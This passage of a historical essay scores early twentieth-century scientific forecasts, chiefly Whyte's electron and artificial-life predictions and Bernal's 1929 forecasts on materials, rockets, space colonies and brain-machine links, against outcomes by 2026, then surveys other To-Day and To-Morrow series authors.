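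In fact the physicist Emil Wiechert had timed cathode rays, which are streams of electrons, against electrical oscillations in the late 1890s. More precise timings followed within three years of Whyte's book. Campbell (1931), in *A Determination of e/m from the Zeeman Effect*, describes how Fritz Kirchner modified Wiechert's method. He accelerated electrons through 2,500 volts and found their speed with a filter driven by a high-frequency oscillator. Charlotte Perry and E. L. Chaffee used the same method at Harvard with up to 20,000 volts. The aim of both experiments was to measure e/m, the electron's charge divided by its mass. At fairly low speeds an electron accelerated through V volts obeys

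e/m = v² / 2V,

so a measured speed v gives e/m directly. If Kirchner's electrons had moved at the speed of light, his answer would have been about 100 times too large. He got 1.7602, in units of ten million electromagnetic units per gram, which means that the electrons were moving at about a tenth of the speed of light.

Whyte's more modest claim, that timing and deflection would disagree, looked more plausible for a while. In 1930, Pierce reported in *Chaffee Aids Research on Absolute Determination of the Ratio of Charge* that Perry and Chaffee's value was 1.761. This agreed exactly with an earlier value from the spectra of atoms, but the best deflection experiments had given 1.769, about half a percent higher. The physicist Raymond Birge had suggested that free electrons and electrons inside atoms might need different values.

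Campbell still considered the matter open in 1931. He pointed out that Perry and Chaffee had needed magnetic fields to focus their beam, and that Kirchner had only estimated one of the corrections in his result. Campbell's own measurements, from the spectra of zinc and cadmium, gave about 1.758. The modern value is 1.7588 for both free and bound electrons, so the gap came from measurement errors.

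Whyte also proposed that the time an electron takes between two points depends only on the length and curvature of its path. In *Time-of-Flight Studies of Electrons in Vacuum* (1964), LaBar, Harter and Birkhoff reported an experiment that tests this directly, although they built their apparatus for another purpose. They sent slow electrons 0.83 metres down a tube lined up with the earth's magnetic field, to keep the field from bending their path. The more energetic electrons arrived first, and the inverse square of the travel time rose linearly with energy, as ordinary mechanics predicts. The trip takes about a microsecond at 2 electronvolts and about a third of that at 15. Light covers the distance in less than 3 nanoseconds. The travel time changed while the length and curvature of the path stayed the same, so the hypothesis is false.

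Whyte (1952), in *The Electric Current*, again examined the role of time in electron physics, 25 years after his prediction. In 1927 he had suggested studying how crystals reflect electrons, and in December of that year Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer published their nickel-crystal experiment. Gehrenbeck (1978), in *Electron diffraction*, recounts that physicists credit this experiment with establishing the electron's wave nature. Whyte had expected such work to replace both waves and particles with something new, but physicists kept both.

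### The start of the experiment, and cancer by 1950

Whyte's claim that knowledge would be adequate to begin evolving an artificial man by 1947 is harder to score than his claim about the institute, because "adequate for the beginning" could mean as little as knowing how to mix chemicals and wait. In 1947 biologists had good evidence that DNA carries heredity in bacteria, but they didn't know its structure. The first well-known experiment of roughly the right kind came in 1953, when Stanley Miller reported passing sparks through methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water vapour for a week and finding amino acids. If that experiment is generously counted as the beginning, it came six years late. The forecast is still false on a strict reading, because nobody yet knows how to get from amino acids to a living cell.

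Whyte wanted the experiment to take place in Switzerland, with wireless bulletins announcing that the first amoeba had fed. The closest experiment is probably the one the American biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*, which have now passed 80,000 generations. It started with living bacteria, so it skipped the stages from chemicals to the first cell, for which Whyte allowed only ten years in his table. Whyte feared that a single slip could destroy the heredity built up over the years. Lenski's team solved this by freezing samples every 500 generations, so a slip sets them back about 75 days.

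His medical forecast was more ambitious. He thought biologists would find a central process controlling each organism, described by a quantity he called f. An organism would live as long as f kept increasing and die when f stopped increasing, and the rate of increase would measure the intensity of the organism's life. He wrote that before about 1950 biologists would know the most important factors affecting f, and cancer would be "easily prevented".

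Quantities that behave like f are easy to find. One is the total oxygen an animal has used, which rises until the animal dies. But knowing that total doesn't help anyone prevent a tumour, and biologists have found no single quantity that does. About 20 million people developed cancer in 2022, and nearly 10 million died of it.

By coincidence, 1950 was an important year for cancer prevention. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer. The studies compared the smoking habits of people with and without the disease. Vaccines now prevent most cervical cancer as well. Cancer turned out to be many diseases with many causes, some avoidable, so people could prevent some cancers without the general theory of life that Whyte thought had to come first.

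He made other medical forecasts without firm dates. He predicted that rejuvenation would "soon be safe and efficient", but it still isn't. He also expected harmless methods to shorten childbirth to a natural minimum. Doctors can now speed up labour with a synthetic hormone, but they have to monitor its use because too much can deprive the baby of oxygen.

### The meeting of physics, biology and psychology

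Whyte was more successful with his general forecast that physics, biology and psychology were about to converge. *Science and Futurology in the To-Day and To-Morrow Series* (2009), an essay on the book series that included *Archimedes*, counts this convergence among its "striking predictions". Physicists and chemists using X-rays did much of the work that revealed the structures of DNA and proteins. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with equations for electric currents crossing a membrane, which fits Whyte's expectation that electrical processes would link the three sciences. Psychology has joined them less completely. Researchers can record the brain activity that goes with seeing a colour, but they don't agree on why the person experiences it.

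But the convergence did not happen for Whyte's reasons. He thought that a spatial arrangement of particles could never account for living things, and that biologists would need new laws of irreversible time. The double helix is a spatial arrangement of particles, and it shows how cells copy their hereditary information. This also undermines his table, because people can read and copy an arrangement without repeating the history that produced it.

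"Prophecy can never be scientific," Whyte warned his readers, and he called forecasting in science perhaps "the most dangerous form of intellectual acrobatics". He thought it was still worth doing if it drew attention to unjustified assumptions and helped experimenters find crucial tests. His electron forecast met that standard because he specified a measurement and how the result would differ from what most physicists expected.

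Whyte deserves some credit for stating his claims clearly, even though the forecast was false, because readers can see where his reasoning went wrong. He did not consider Wiechert's timings and gave too little weight to the indirect evidence for the calculated speeds. Readers can learn less from Butler's undated forecast of machine supremacy. Whyte's clarity is no reason to trust his other dates, though. All three of his deadlines, in 1940, 1947 and about 1950, passed without the discoveries he expected.

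## J. D. Bernal's method and forecasts, 1929

Bernal was 27 and a lecturer in crystallography at Cambridge when *The World, The Flesh and The Devil* came out in 1929. In the first chapter he explained how a scientist should forecast. In the rest of the book he applied his method to the three struggles in the title: with the material world, the human body, and people's own desires and fears. Unlike Whyte, he set no deadlines for his forecasts.

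### How to forecast scientifically

Bernal began by warning against two errors. One is to let desire shape the forecast, because most people expect the future to make up for whatever the present lacks. The other is to take the present for granted and mistake the accidents of one's own society for laws of nature. He thought desire distorted forecasts of the near future more, where forecasters still care about the people involved, and taking the present for granted distorted distant forecasts more.

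Bernal then borrowed a principle from Charles Lyell, the geologist who explained mountains and valleys by slow processes that people can still observe, such as erosion. Bernal applied it to the future, reasoning that the forces already at work determine what comes next. A forecaster should extend visible tendencies, then ask how people will apply what they know and what more they will learn along the same lines. Unlike Lyell, who could check his account of the past against the rocks, a forecaster has nothing to check against until the future arrives.

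Because everything in the future depends on everything else, Bernal followed one field at a time as if the others stayed the same, then combined the results. The combined forecast had to be consistent at every stage. A development can't happen before the things it requires, and it may never happen if something else makes it pointless. For example, nobody would need to manufacture synthetic food if animals could run directly on blood.

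Bernal admitted that this method could not predict how fast any field would develop. Since the fields affect one another, a forecaster who doesn't know the rates doesn't know the order of events either. Twelve developments can arrive in about 479 million different orders, and checking for consistency rules out the impossible ones but usually leaves a great many. He also admitted that there was "a considerable chance" of an unforeseen discovery important enough to divert everything. He left such discoveries out because the only alternative he saw was to give up forecasting. The philosopher Karl Popper later argued that nobody can predict knowledge that people do not yet have.

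Bernal soon mixed the fields he had meant to treat separately. In the chapter on the material world, he was supposed to assume that people would stay as they are, but he had to assume that their interests would change, because otherwise life in a sealed space colony would be too dull. When he combined the fields near the end of the book to check his forecasts for consistency, he found that two of them conflicted, because people with mechanical bodies would no longer need the sealed colonies he had spent several pages designing.

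### Twelve forecasts

The table lists twelve of Bernal's forecasts, beginning with claims about what is possible and ending with claims about order. He dated none of them, though he thought designed materials would come "soon".

| Forecast | Type | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists will design materials molecule by molecule | Possibility | True |
| Planned research will employ hundreds of people for many years | Possibility | True |
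| Rockets will take people off the earth | Possibility | True |
| Spacecraft will sail on sunlight | Possibility | True on a small scale |
| Surgeons will join nerves permanently to apparatus | Possibility | True in medicine |
| Factories will make food, eventually by pure chemistry | Possibility | Partly true |
| Radio waves will carry power efficiently | Possibility | Partly true, mostly over very short distances |
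| The age of metals will pass | Possibility | Has not happened |
| Machines will keep human brains alive without bodies | Possibility | Has not happened |
| People will settle permanently in space once they have mastered space travel | Order | Has not happened |
| Minds will link up once nerves can be joined to apparatus | Order | Partly true, with very simple signals |
| People will make artificial life, then improve on it | Order | Partly true, starting from natural cells |

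By this count, five forecasts have come true, four have partly come true and three have not. The score depends on which forecasts are included. This list omits Bernal's suggestion that a Professor Japolsky's "magneto-fugal waves" might already have solved both space travel and wireless power, when they had solved neither.

The book's fame makes the score harder to interpret. Saunders (2019) recalls in *Futurology* that the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called it "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made". But Bernal and Whyte both published in a series that, according to Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931*, ran to 110 volumes by more than 100 writers. Bernal's reputation, like Butler's, may therefore owe something to a selection effect.

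Bernal was a crystallographer, and his forecasts about materials were among his best. In 2025 Susumu Kitagawa, Richard Robson and Omar Yaghi won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for porous crystals that chemists assemble from metal ions and carbon-based links. The Nobel committee called the work "molecular architecture", a phrase Bernal also used. Bernal wrongly assumed that new materials would replace the old ones. About half the weight of a Boeing 787 is carbon fibre and other composites, but most of the rest is aluminium, titanium and steel.

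He expected engineers to solve two problems of energy: using sunlight directly and sending power by radio. Solar panels now produce more than 7% of the world's electricity. Radio power has done much worse, because a beam spreads out as it travels. Its width at a distance L is roughly

λL / D,

where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the transmitter. Broadcasters in 1929 used wavelengths of around 300 metres. At that wavelength, a transmitter 300 metres wide would produce a beam about as wide as the distance it had travelled, and most of the power would miss the receiver. Much shorter waves work better. In 1975 engineers in California used microwaves to send more than 30 kilowatts about a mile, but most wireless power today goes to phones lying on a charging pad.

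Food production has changed less than Bernal hoped. Companies grow protein from fungi and bacteria in tanks, and in 2021 researchers in Tianjin made starch from carbon dioxide in a laboratory, but nearly all food still comes from farms.

Bernal's forecast that scientists would work in groups of hundreds came true quickly. He compared the scientist of his day to a hunter working alone or in a small party, and thought science would have to change as humanity had when it took up farming. Within 16 years of the book, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had employed more than 100,000 people. In 2015 a paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors.

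### Rockets, sails and colonies

Bernal was right about rockets but misjudged the main obstacle. He thought a large rocket would need a mass of gas about equal to its own weight, and he found it hard to imagine how it could carry enough. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the relevant equation in 1903:

starting mass / final mass = e^(Δv / u),

where Δv is the total change in speed the rocket needs and u is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, the rocket must weigh about 23 times as much at the start as at the end. The problem was therefore much worse than Bernal thought, but engineers solved it by building rockets in stages that drop away when empty. The American physicist Robert Goddard had described this solution in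 1919.

Bernal hoped that radio power would remove half the difficulty, presumably by supplying the rocket with energy from outside. Nobody has launched a spacecraft that way. He was right that rockets needed a great deal of energy, but he picked the wrong way of providing it. Claims about the order in which technologies will arrive are risky because a step that looks necessary may be only one of several routes.

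Some of Bernal's smaller guesses were very good. He suggested that beams of electrically charged atoms might eventually drive spacecraft. Thousands of satellites now have such engines, although the engines are far too weak to lift anything off the ground. He also thought the first space travellers, if they came back at all, would have to abandon their machine and come down by parachute. In 1961 Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, ejected from his capsule about seven kilometres up and landed by parachute.

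Bernal's solar sail would have covered acres. The first solar sail to work between planets, Japan's IKAROS, was launched in 2010 and measured about a twentieth of an acre. Near the earth, sunlight pushes on a perfectly reflecting acre with a force equal to the weight of about four grams. Because the push is continuous, a sail can build up a high speed, but only if the spacecraft is extremely light.

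Bernal's space colonies remain far off. He proposed hollow globes ten miles across, each with 20,000 or 30,000 inhabitants, built mostly from asteroids and able to recycle everything. He thought that, without gravity, building one would not be a great feat of engineering. The International Space Station completed 25 years of continuous occupation in November 2025, but its crews come home after months and depend on supplies from Earth.

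The air alone shows how large the job would be. Bernal described a living space eight miles across, which would hold about 1.3 billion tonnes of air at normal pressure, roughly three million times the mass of the International Space Station. The air would also push outwards on the walls. A spherical shell with radius r and internal pressure p needs a thickness of

t = pr / 2s,

where s is the stress the material can safely bear. For ordinary air pressure and a good steel, t is about 1.6 metres. When the physicist Gerard O'Neill adapted the design in the 1970s, he made it only 500 metres across and set it spinning to imitate gravity. Bernal had expected people to adjust to weightlessness, but astronauts lose bone and muscle even when they exercise for about two hours a day.

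Bernal's main reason for leaving the earth was to get more energy. He correctly calculated that the earth catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's output. But that is still thousands of times as much energy as people use, so nobody has yet needed to leave to get more.

### Brains joined to machines

Bernal thought that a person who lived mainly by thinking had little use for arms, legs and a stomach. In what he called a "fable", people would spend 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies and then have surgeons move their brains into short cylinders. A machine would supply blood, the eyes would look into an optical box connected to telescopes and microscopes, and the nerves would control mechanical limbs. He also wanted new senses for radio waves, X-rays and infrared light.

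Bernal based his forecast that nerves could be connected to machines on physiologists' earlier finding that nerve impulses are electrical. He therefore thought that making the connection was a matter of delicate surgery. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, have proved him right, and more than a million people have received one.

Implants in the brain are newer. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. A computer turns his brain signals into speech, and he used it every day for two years without researchers present and held a full-time job. About 120 people in China have had brain implants for more than a month and still have them, according to a laboratory's chief scientist cited in *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (脑机新声, 2026). In March 2026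 Chinese regulators approved an implant that lets some people with spinal injuries grasp objects using an air-powered glove. The American company Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026.

These numbers are small, and it is not clear how long the devices will last. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that follow-up is incomplete and that some studies count the same patients. Bernal used the word "permanently". Hearing implants have met that standard over decades of use, but brain implants have not. Doctors also use implants to restore lost abilities, whereas Bernal wanted to add new ones. In 2013, however, researchers at Duke University gave rats a sense of infrared light by wiring a detector to their brains.

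Bernal was much too hopeful about keeping a brain alive outside the body. He wrote that someone had already done it with a dog, and that this was "three-quarters of the way" to doing it with a person. He was probably thinking of the Soviet physiologist Sergei Brukhonenko, who kept a dog's severed head alive on a pump in the 1920s. Almost a century later, nobody has done it with a person. In 2019 a team at Yale University restored some activity in the cells of pigs' brains four hours after death, but the brains showed no sign of consciousness. Bernal had warned that rates of development were unpredictable, but calling the work three-quarters done requires knowing how much is left.

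Linked minds are further away still. Bernal expected people to share memories and feelings. He thought a group could eventually outlive its members, because each would pass their memories to the others before dying. In an experiment published in 2019, two people watching a computer game told a third, who couldn't see the whole screen, whether to rotate a falling block. Electrodes on the scalp picked up each sender's single yes-or-no choice, and magnetic pulses made the receiver see a flash for "yes". Exchanging memories would require knowing how the brain stores them.

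### The reply to Whyte

Whyte had argued that building a mammal must take at least a million years. Bernal agreed that artificial life would develop slowly if people made a simple organism and left it to evolve, but he wrote that "there is no need to wait for it". He expected people to use artificial life as a tool, let it evolve freely only in experiments, and improve on it themselves.

Bernal had a good reason for thinking that design could be faster than evolution, which can only modify what already exists. His example was a part of the fish's gut that became an air bladder and then a lung. Biologists now think the lung came first, but the argument still holds. A designer can start again when an old plan gets in the way, and can use materials that no living thing has contained.

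Bernal's reply removes Whyte's minimum by pointing to a shortcut, but it doesn't estimate how long the shortcut would take. Bernal also started with the human brain, which had already taken evolution billions of years to produce, and so avoided the hardest part of Whyte's problem.

Researchers often speed evolution up instead of doing without it. In the early 1990s the American chemical engineer Frances Arnold wanted an enzyme to work in a solvent that normally disables it. She made random changes to its gene, because nobody knew enough to design the right ones. She then kept the variant that worked best and repeated the process. By the third generation the enzyme worked 256 times as well in the solvent as the original. Bernal was correct that people needn't wait for evolution, but he underestimated how useful it would be to people who wanted faster results.

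Bernal expected his space colonies to evolve. They would build copies of themselves and compete for sunlight and raw material, until some left for other stars. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, compares his view with Butler's in *Lucubratio Ebria*, where machines are extra human limbs. In Bernal's book, people and machines merge, so there is no separate race of machines to take over.

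### Why he missed the computer

Every improved mind in Bernal's book begins as a human brain, to which he gave new senses, a longer life and connections to other brains. He never suggested building a mind without a human brain, though his reasoning led almost that far. He claimed that synthetic apparatus could replace a brain cell without interrupting consciousness. If so, it could presumably replace all of them, and somebody could then build the same apparatus without starting from a person.

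The other writers in the series missed the computer as well. In *Automaton* (1928), H. Stafford Hatfield wrote that machines already had better limbs and senses than people and now needed a "mechanical brain". He assumed that steering an aircraft would be too complicated for such a brain. Ego Media and Saunders both argue that mechanical calculators had become so impressive that people didn't think to look for an electronic one. Governments used punched-card machines to count their censuses, and from 1928 the British army had a mechanical device that aimed anti-aircraft guns.

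This explains Hatfield's mistake better than Bernal's, since Bernal knew that nerves were electrical and expected engineers to connect them to electrical equipment. His method may partly explain his mistake. He put machines in the chapter on the material world and thinking in the chapters on the body and the mind, and he developed each field as though the others would not change. A thinking machine belongs to both subjects, so he had no obvious place to consider one. Bernal did worry that science might become too hard for the number of able people available, but the remedies he discussed were education, better theories and better organization.

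Bernal left computers out of his forecasts, though they were not entirely unforeseeable in 1929. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, and in 1927 Cecil Chisholm, another writer in the same book series, thought that punched-card machines were close to thinking. Electronic computers arrived within 15 years of Bernal's book, and he soon wanted one for the huge amount of arithmetic needed to work out crystal structures from X-rays. After the war he ran a research group at Birkbeck College in London and hired Andrew Booth to lead its work on mathematical methods. Birkbeck (2020) quotes the college's report for 1947–48, which announced an electronic computer to relieve scientists of an "almost crushing weight of arithmetic work".

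Bernal's own rule was that a development in one field can make whole sections of another unnecessary, and computers may have done that to his colonies and his brains in cylinders. He assumed that exploring space meant sending people, but computer-controlled probes have visited every other planet, while nobody has gone beyond the neighbourhood of the Moon. He also considered the objection that responsive machines outside an unaltered body might give people all the control they needed, and replied that human limitations would matter sooner or later. The objection has held up well so far, since most people who want a better memory or a longer reach use a phone.

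Saunders is generous in crediting Bernal with effectively imagining the World Wide Web. The worldwide wireless network Bernal imagined connected brains directly, without the web's computers and stored pages.

### An even chance

Bernal gave "about an even chance" to the whole scheme or something like it. Suppose it needs four things: colonies in space, brains in machines, linked minds and enough people willing to go through with it. If these are independent and equally likely, each must have a probability of

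0.5^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

for the whole to have a probability of 0.5. That is very confident for an author who thought unforeseen discoveries could divert everything. The four are not really independent, because a brain in a machine would find space easier to live in and other minds easier to join. The words "something like it" also help him. Even so, he had to think each part considerably more likely than not, or else count a scheme with parts missing.

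Bernal gave reasons for the estimate but no calculation. He argued that people had developed intelligence to feed themselves, and that science would soon make food and comfort plentiful. Most people might be content with that, but scientists would go on investigating for its own sake. They would gain money and independence until they and people like them, perhaps a tenth of humanity, became a separate species. The rest might stay on Earth in a "human zoo", managed so well that they wouldn't know it.

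Part of this was a political forecast, which has turned out to be wrong. Bernal, a Marxist, thought it very probable that the world would have to pass through "complete proletarian dictatorship" before science could become independent. He doubted that an ordinary capitalist state would let a scientific corporation grow rich and powerful enough. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Organizations with large funds have pursued his technologies, as he predicted, but a capitalist state has allowed them to do so. SpaceX, an American company, now launches most of the mass put into orbit worldwide, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, also co-founded Neuralink.

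In October 1929, *The Secret of the Atom*, a review of the book in The Spectator, suggested that Bernal had written it "perhaps with his tongue slightly in his cheek". The scheme is playful in places, but Bernal stated a probability and gave his reasons, so it is fairer to judge him on his forecast than to judge Butler on his.

### The psychological obstacles

Bernal's "devil" was human psychology. He thought progress could stop if people lost the ability or the desire to think creatively. If psychologists taught people to satisfy their ordinary desires, humanity might settle into a pleasant life of eating, dancing and making love. Bernal also expected many people to hate what he proposed, and said he had felt that distaste himself while imagining it.

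Bernal described the outcome as a race between people's hostility to machines and the power of those who build them, both of which grow as change speeds up. The builders had always won so far, but he thought they could still lose if a severe crisis, most likely caused by society's failure to adjust to new machines, gave their opponents an opening. He could not say which side was gaining, so this part of the book explains how his forecasts might fail but does not make them more precise.

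Events since then suggest that Bernal was right to worry about motives, though hatred of machines has mattered less than cost and politics. *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists* (McCray, 2015) describes Project Orion, an American plan for a spaceship driven by nuclear explosions. The physicist Freeman Dyson and others spent years on it and flew a small model with ordinary explosives. The project ended in 1965, after a treaty banned nuclear tests in space and the Air Force lost interest.

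Dyson later judged Bernal's book largely accurate in a lecture. He gave it at Birkbeck in May 1972, in a series named after Bernal, according to Impearls (2002), which republished it. The occasion was friendly, and it was a very good year for space travel, with Moon landings in April and December. Nobody has walked on the Moon since, chiefly because governments stopped paying for the missions. Someone scoring the book today would have good reason to rate its chapter on space lower than Dyson did, and its warning about motives higher.

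The distaste he feared is clearer in genetics. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Many countries forbid such editing, though in large part because of the medical risk. McCray concludes that scientists have mastered the World and begun to improve the Flesh, while the Devil remains in charge. "Mastered" is too strong, since nobody has built a colony, but the order of difficulty looks right.

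### The foreword of 1968

Bernal reread the book in November 1968 and thought it still had "validity in its own right". He said he had underestimated the growth in energy supplies because he wrote before anyone discovered nuclear fission. That discovery came in December 1938, less than ten years after the book, and was the kind of surprise he had said he couldn't include. The Spectator's reviewer had credited him with predicting that people would tap the energy of the atom, but the colonies in the book run on sunlight.

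Bernal praised the laser and the computer, but he called the double helix the greatest discovery in modern science. He still considered the chapter on the devil the most important, though he now found it too dependent on Freud. He expected research on memory and animal behaviour to improve it.

Bernal wrote that the chapters combining his three fields needed the most alteration and "real predictive power". His method was supposed to produce its results in these chapters, and they contain his estimate of an even chance. He neither repeated nor withdrew that estimate, and he did not reconsider where better minds might come from. Researchers had been working on artificial intelligence under that name for more than a decade, but he mentioned computers only for their use in guidance and communications.

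## Other forecasts from the same period

Whyte's and Bernal's books belonged to To-Day and To-Morrow, a 110-volume series that the Cambridge scholar C. K. Ogden edited for the publisher Kegan Paul between 1923 and 1931. Other volumes in the series, and a few similar books, show which of the two men's habits and mistakes were common at the time.

Most authors in the series described the present state of a subject and then its future. According to Ego Media, they usually looked about a lifetime ahead. The subjects included war, clothes, sleep and the novel, and the contributors included the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the suffragette Sylvia Pankhurst. The first book, *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), by the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, went through nine American printings in fifteen months.

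Whyte's horizons were unusual by these standards. His deadlines were only 13 to 23 years away, while his artificial mammal needed a million years. Bernal, unusually, gave no dates. Other authors were less cautious. Saunders describes a 1927 volume by Oliver Stewart, who expected air travellers to take small rotor aircraft for short trips and flying boats for long ones. In 1928, just after the first successful talking picture came out, the critic Ernest Betts wrote that films would still be silent in a hundred years. He added the condition "if it is true to itself", which would have let him dismiss any sound film as untrue to the art.

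### Could prophecy be a science?

H. G. Wells argued for scientific forecasting in *The Discovery of the Future* (1902), a lecture at the Royal Institution in London. Like Bernal after him, he took geology as his model and thought people could reason forward from present causes as geologists reasoned back to the past. He expected to predict the general course of history but not individual lives, just as one can predict the shape of a heap of sand tipped from a cart but not where each grain will land. He therefore had to argue that individuals make little difference to history, and he suggested that swapping Caesar and Napoleon at birth would have changed nothing important.

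The comparison with sand works only if each discovery has a small effect. But a single discovery, such as nuclear fission, can change industry and war within a decade, and a forecaster who knows only the general trend will miss it.

In *Sibylla or the Revival of Prophecy* (1927), C. A. Mace, who taught logic and psychology at the University of St Andrews, asked whether prophecy could be a science. His answer was roughly that it could become one but did not yet have the data. Scientists preferred experiments they could finish and publish quickly, so nobody could say whether cold winters came in cycles of seventy or eighty years, which he called a "ridiculously easy problem". He wanted children to continue their parents' experiments. Until the data existed, he thought forecasters should extend the curves of present developments, allow for other influences and predict general tendencies rather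 than particular events.

Mace also thought that a genuine prophet "tells you neither what he wants nor what he fears". He rejected two volumes of the series for this reason, calling one pure propaganda. Bernal gave a similar warning about desire two years later.

Mace advised keeping to general tendencies, but forecasts of this kind are hard to get wrong, which makes them much less useful. He held that evolution proceeds by differentiation, in which things grow apart, and by integration, in which they come together. He used differentiation to explain why business and culture had separated, and integration to explain why they were joining up again. Because his theory fit both outcomes, it couldn't help anyone choose between them. He was more useful when he went against his own advice and made specific predictions. For example, he predicted that famous professors would lecture by television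 to classes of perhaps ten million, with recordings for later students. Online courses now work much like this, although few have had even a million students.

### Twelve claims and their outcomes

The table gives twelve forecasts by four authors. T. Baron Russell, who called himself an optimist in *A Hundred Years Hence* (1905), wrote before the series began. Haldane first gave his forecasts in a talk at Cambridge in February 1923. A. M. Low, an engineer who had worked on radio-controlled aircraft, wrote *Wireless Possibilities* (1924) for the series and *The Future* (1925). The Earl of Birkenhead, a lawyer and politician, published *The World in 2030* in 1930. These forecasts are an illustrative sample, chosen because they are easy to check, and can't be used to calculate a success rate.

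| Author | Forecast | Date given | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | People will have given up meat entirely | 2000 | False |
| Russell | Splitting and recombining water will be the universal source of power | 1950 | False |
| Russell | People will not fly to work | About 2005 | True, with few exceptions |
| Haldane | Light will cost a fiftieth of its 1923 price | 1973 | Much cheaper, but probably not by that much in homes |
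| Haldane | A baby will develop entirely outside the body | 1951 | False |
| Haldane | Wind, with hydrogen for storage, may power England | About 2323 | Wind power arrived centuries early, mostly without hydrogen |
| Low | People will chat to friends on pocket wireless sets | "A few years" after 1924 | True, but about fifty years late |
| Low | Loudspeakers and television will replace the morning paper | 2025 | Largely true |
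| Low | Everyone will wear one-piece suits of synthetic felt | 2025 | False |
| Birkenhead | Coal will be a fuel of the past | 2030 | Almost certain to fail |
| Birkenhead | Farming will be gone or in decay in "civilised lands" | 2030 | Almost certain to fail |
| Birkenhead | Factory hands will work 16 or perhaps 24 hours a week | 2030 | Almost certain to fail |

The forecasts about energy show how differently authors could reason from the same worry. Russell expected coal to run out and proposed to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, then burn them together. He called this an inexhaustible supply of energy. But burning the hydrogen gives back no more energy than it took to split the water, and in practice much less. If the splitting is 70% efficient and a generator turns half of the hydrogen's energy into electricity, the amount returned is

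0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

of the original electricity. Haldane used the same chemistry correctly, as a way to store power from windmills for calm days. His mistake was the date. He suggested four hundred years, but Britain's first commercial wind farm opened in 1991 and wind supplied about 30% of the country's electricity in 2024.

Haldane also wrote that he did not "much believe" in commercial atomic power, on thermodynamic grounds that he didn't explain. Britain opened a nuclear power station 33 years after his talk. Birkenhead had no scientific training, but relied on what he called the best scientific opinion to predict that physicists would solve the problem before 2030. He was closer to the truth than Haldane, though he expected the fuel to be water. He put the energy in a pound of water at ten million horsepower-hours, which is about what its hydrogen would release if it fused into helium,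 as hydrogen does in the sun. Nuclear power stations split uranium instead, and produce about 9% of the world's electricity.

Birkenhead assumed that this new energy would be so cheap that nobody would mine coal for fuel. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, but the world burned more coal that year than ever before. He also expected cheap power to shorten the working week. Full-time workers in Britain still average about 37 hours, and people have taken much of the gain from higher output as higher pay rather than shorter hours.

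The forecasts about food failed for a similar reason. Russell argued that a growing population could not spare land for pasture, since crops feed more people per acre, and that people would come to find meat disgusting. He was right that crops need less land, but farmers learned to grow far more on each acre and richer people bought more meat. World meat production more than tripled between 1961 and 2000. Haldane and Birkenhead thought chemists would make sugar from wood and build proteins from simpler substances, for which Haldane allowed 120 years, until 2043. Birkenhead added that factories could grow steak from a piece of living meat. Singapore approved the sale of chicken grown from cells in 2020, but the quantities are tiny.

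Birkenhead named Haldane as a model and did not reach these conclusions independently. Both books include water power in the Himalayan foothills, aluminium from clay, and nitrogen-fixing microbes whose ancestors could live only in a laboratory. Treating the agreement between the two books as extra evidence would mean counting much of Haldane's opinion twice.

Haldane put his forecast about babies in an imaginary essay written by a student 150 years in the future. In the essay, scientists produce the first child grown outside the body in 1951, and France is producing 60,000 a year by 1968. He based the idea on experiments in which biologists had kept rabbit embryos alive in serum for some days. In 1978 a woman gave birth to the first child conceived in a laboratory dish, but nobody has grown a child entirely outside the body. In 2019 Saunders, encouraged by an artificial womb for premature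 lambs, suggested that Haldane's prediction might come true by 2023, a century after he made it.

Haldane called his forecast about light "fairly safe". His reason was that 95% of a lamp's radiation was invisible. Removing all of that waste would give

1 / 0.05 = 20

times as much light for the same power, so the rest of the fiftyfold fall had to come from cheaper electricity. In 1973 most homes still used filament bulbs that wasted nearly as much as those of 1923.

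Low's prediction of a pocket wireless set was a good guess about what people would want. He thought radio would soon do practically everything people did with their voices. But radios then used glass valves and heavy batteries, and the transistor, which made small sets practical, did not appear until 1947. An engineer at Motorola made the first public call on a handheld mobile phone in 1973.

### How fast the next century would move

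Russell and Birkenhead both used the previous century to judge the next one. Russell thought the world had changed far more between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, and far more in the 1890s than in the first decade of the 1800s. He concluded that progress had been accelerating, especially since about 1880, and that a forecaster was more likely to be too timid than too bold.

Birkenhead expected at least as much change by 2030 as there had been since 1830. He assumed that physics, chemistry and biology would keep advancing at about the same rate, though he allowed that growing interest from industry and governments might speed them up. He thought progress was uneven. Railway engines had become larger since the 1860s but still worked on the same principles, and he warned that aeroplanes might stagnate in the same way.

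These assumptions lead to very different centuries. At a steady pace, a hundred years bring a hundred years' worth of progress. If the pace doubles every 25 years, they bring

(25 / ln 2) × (2⁴ − 1) ≈ 541

years' worth at the starting pace. The doubling time is invented, and the comparison lacks a unit, as Butler's did. E. E. Fournier d'Albe (1925), in *Quo Vadimus?*, also relied on acceleration. He argued that twenty years of dodging motor traffic had already made people more agile, and asked what 200 years of ever faster progress would do. He did at least notice that the acceleration coincided with a similar increase in the use of coal and oil.

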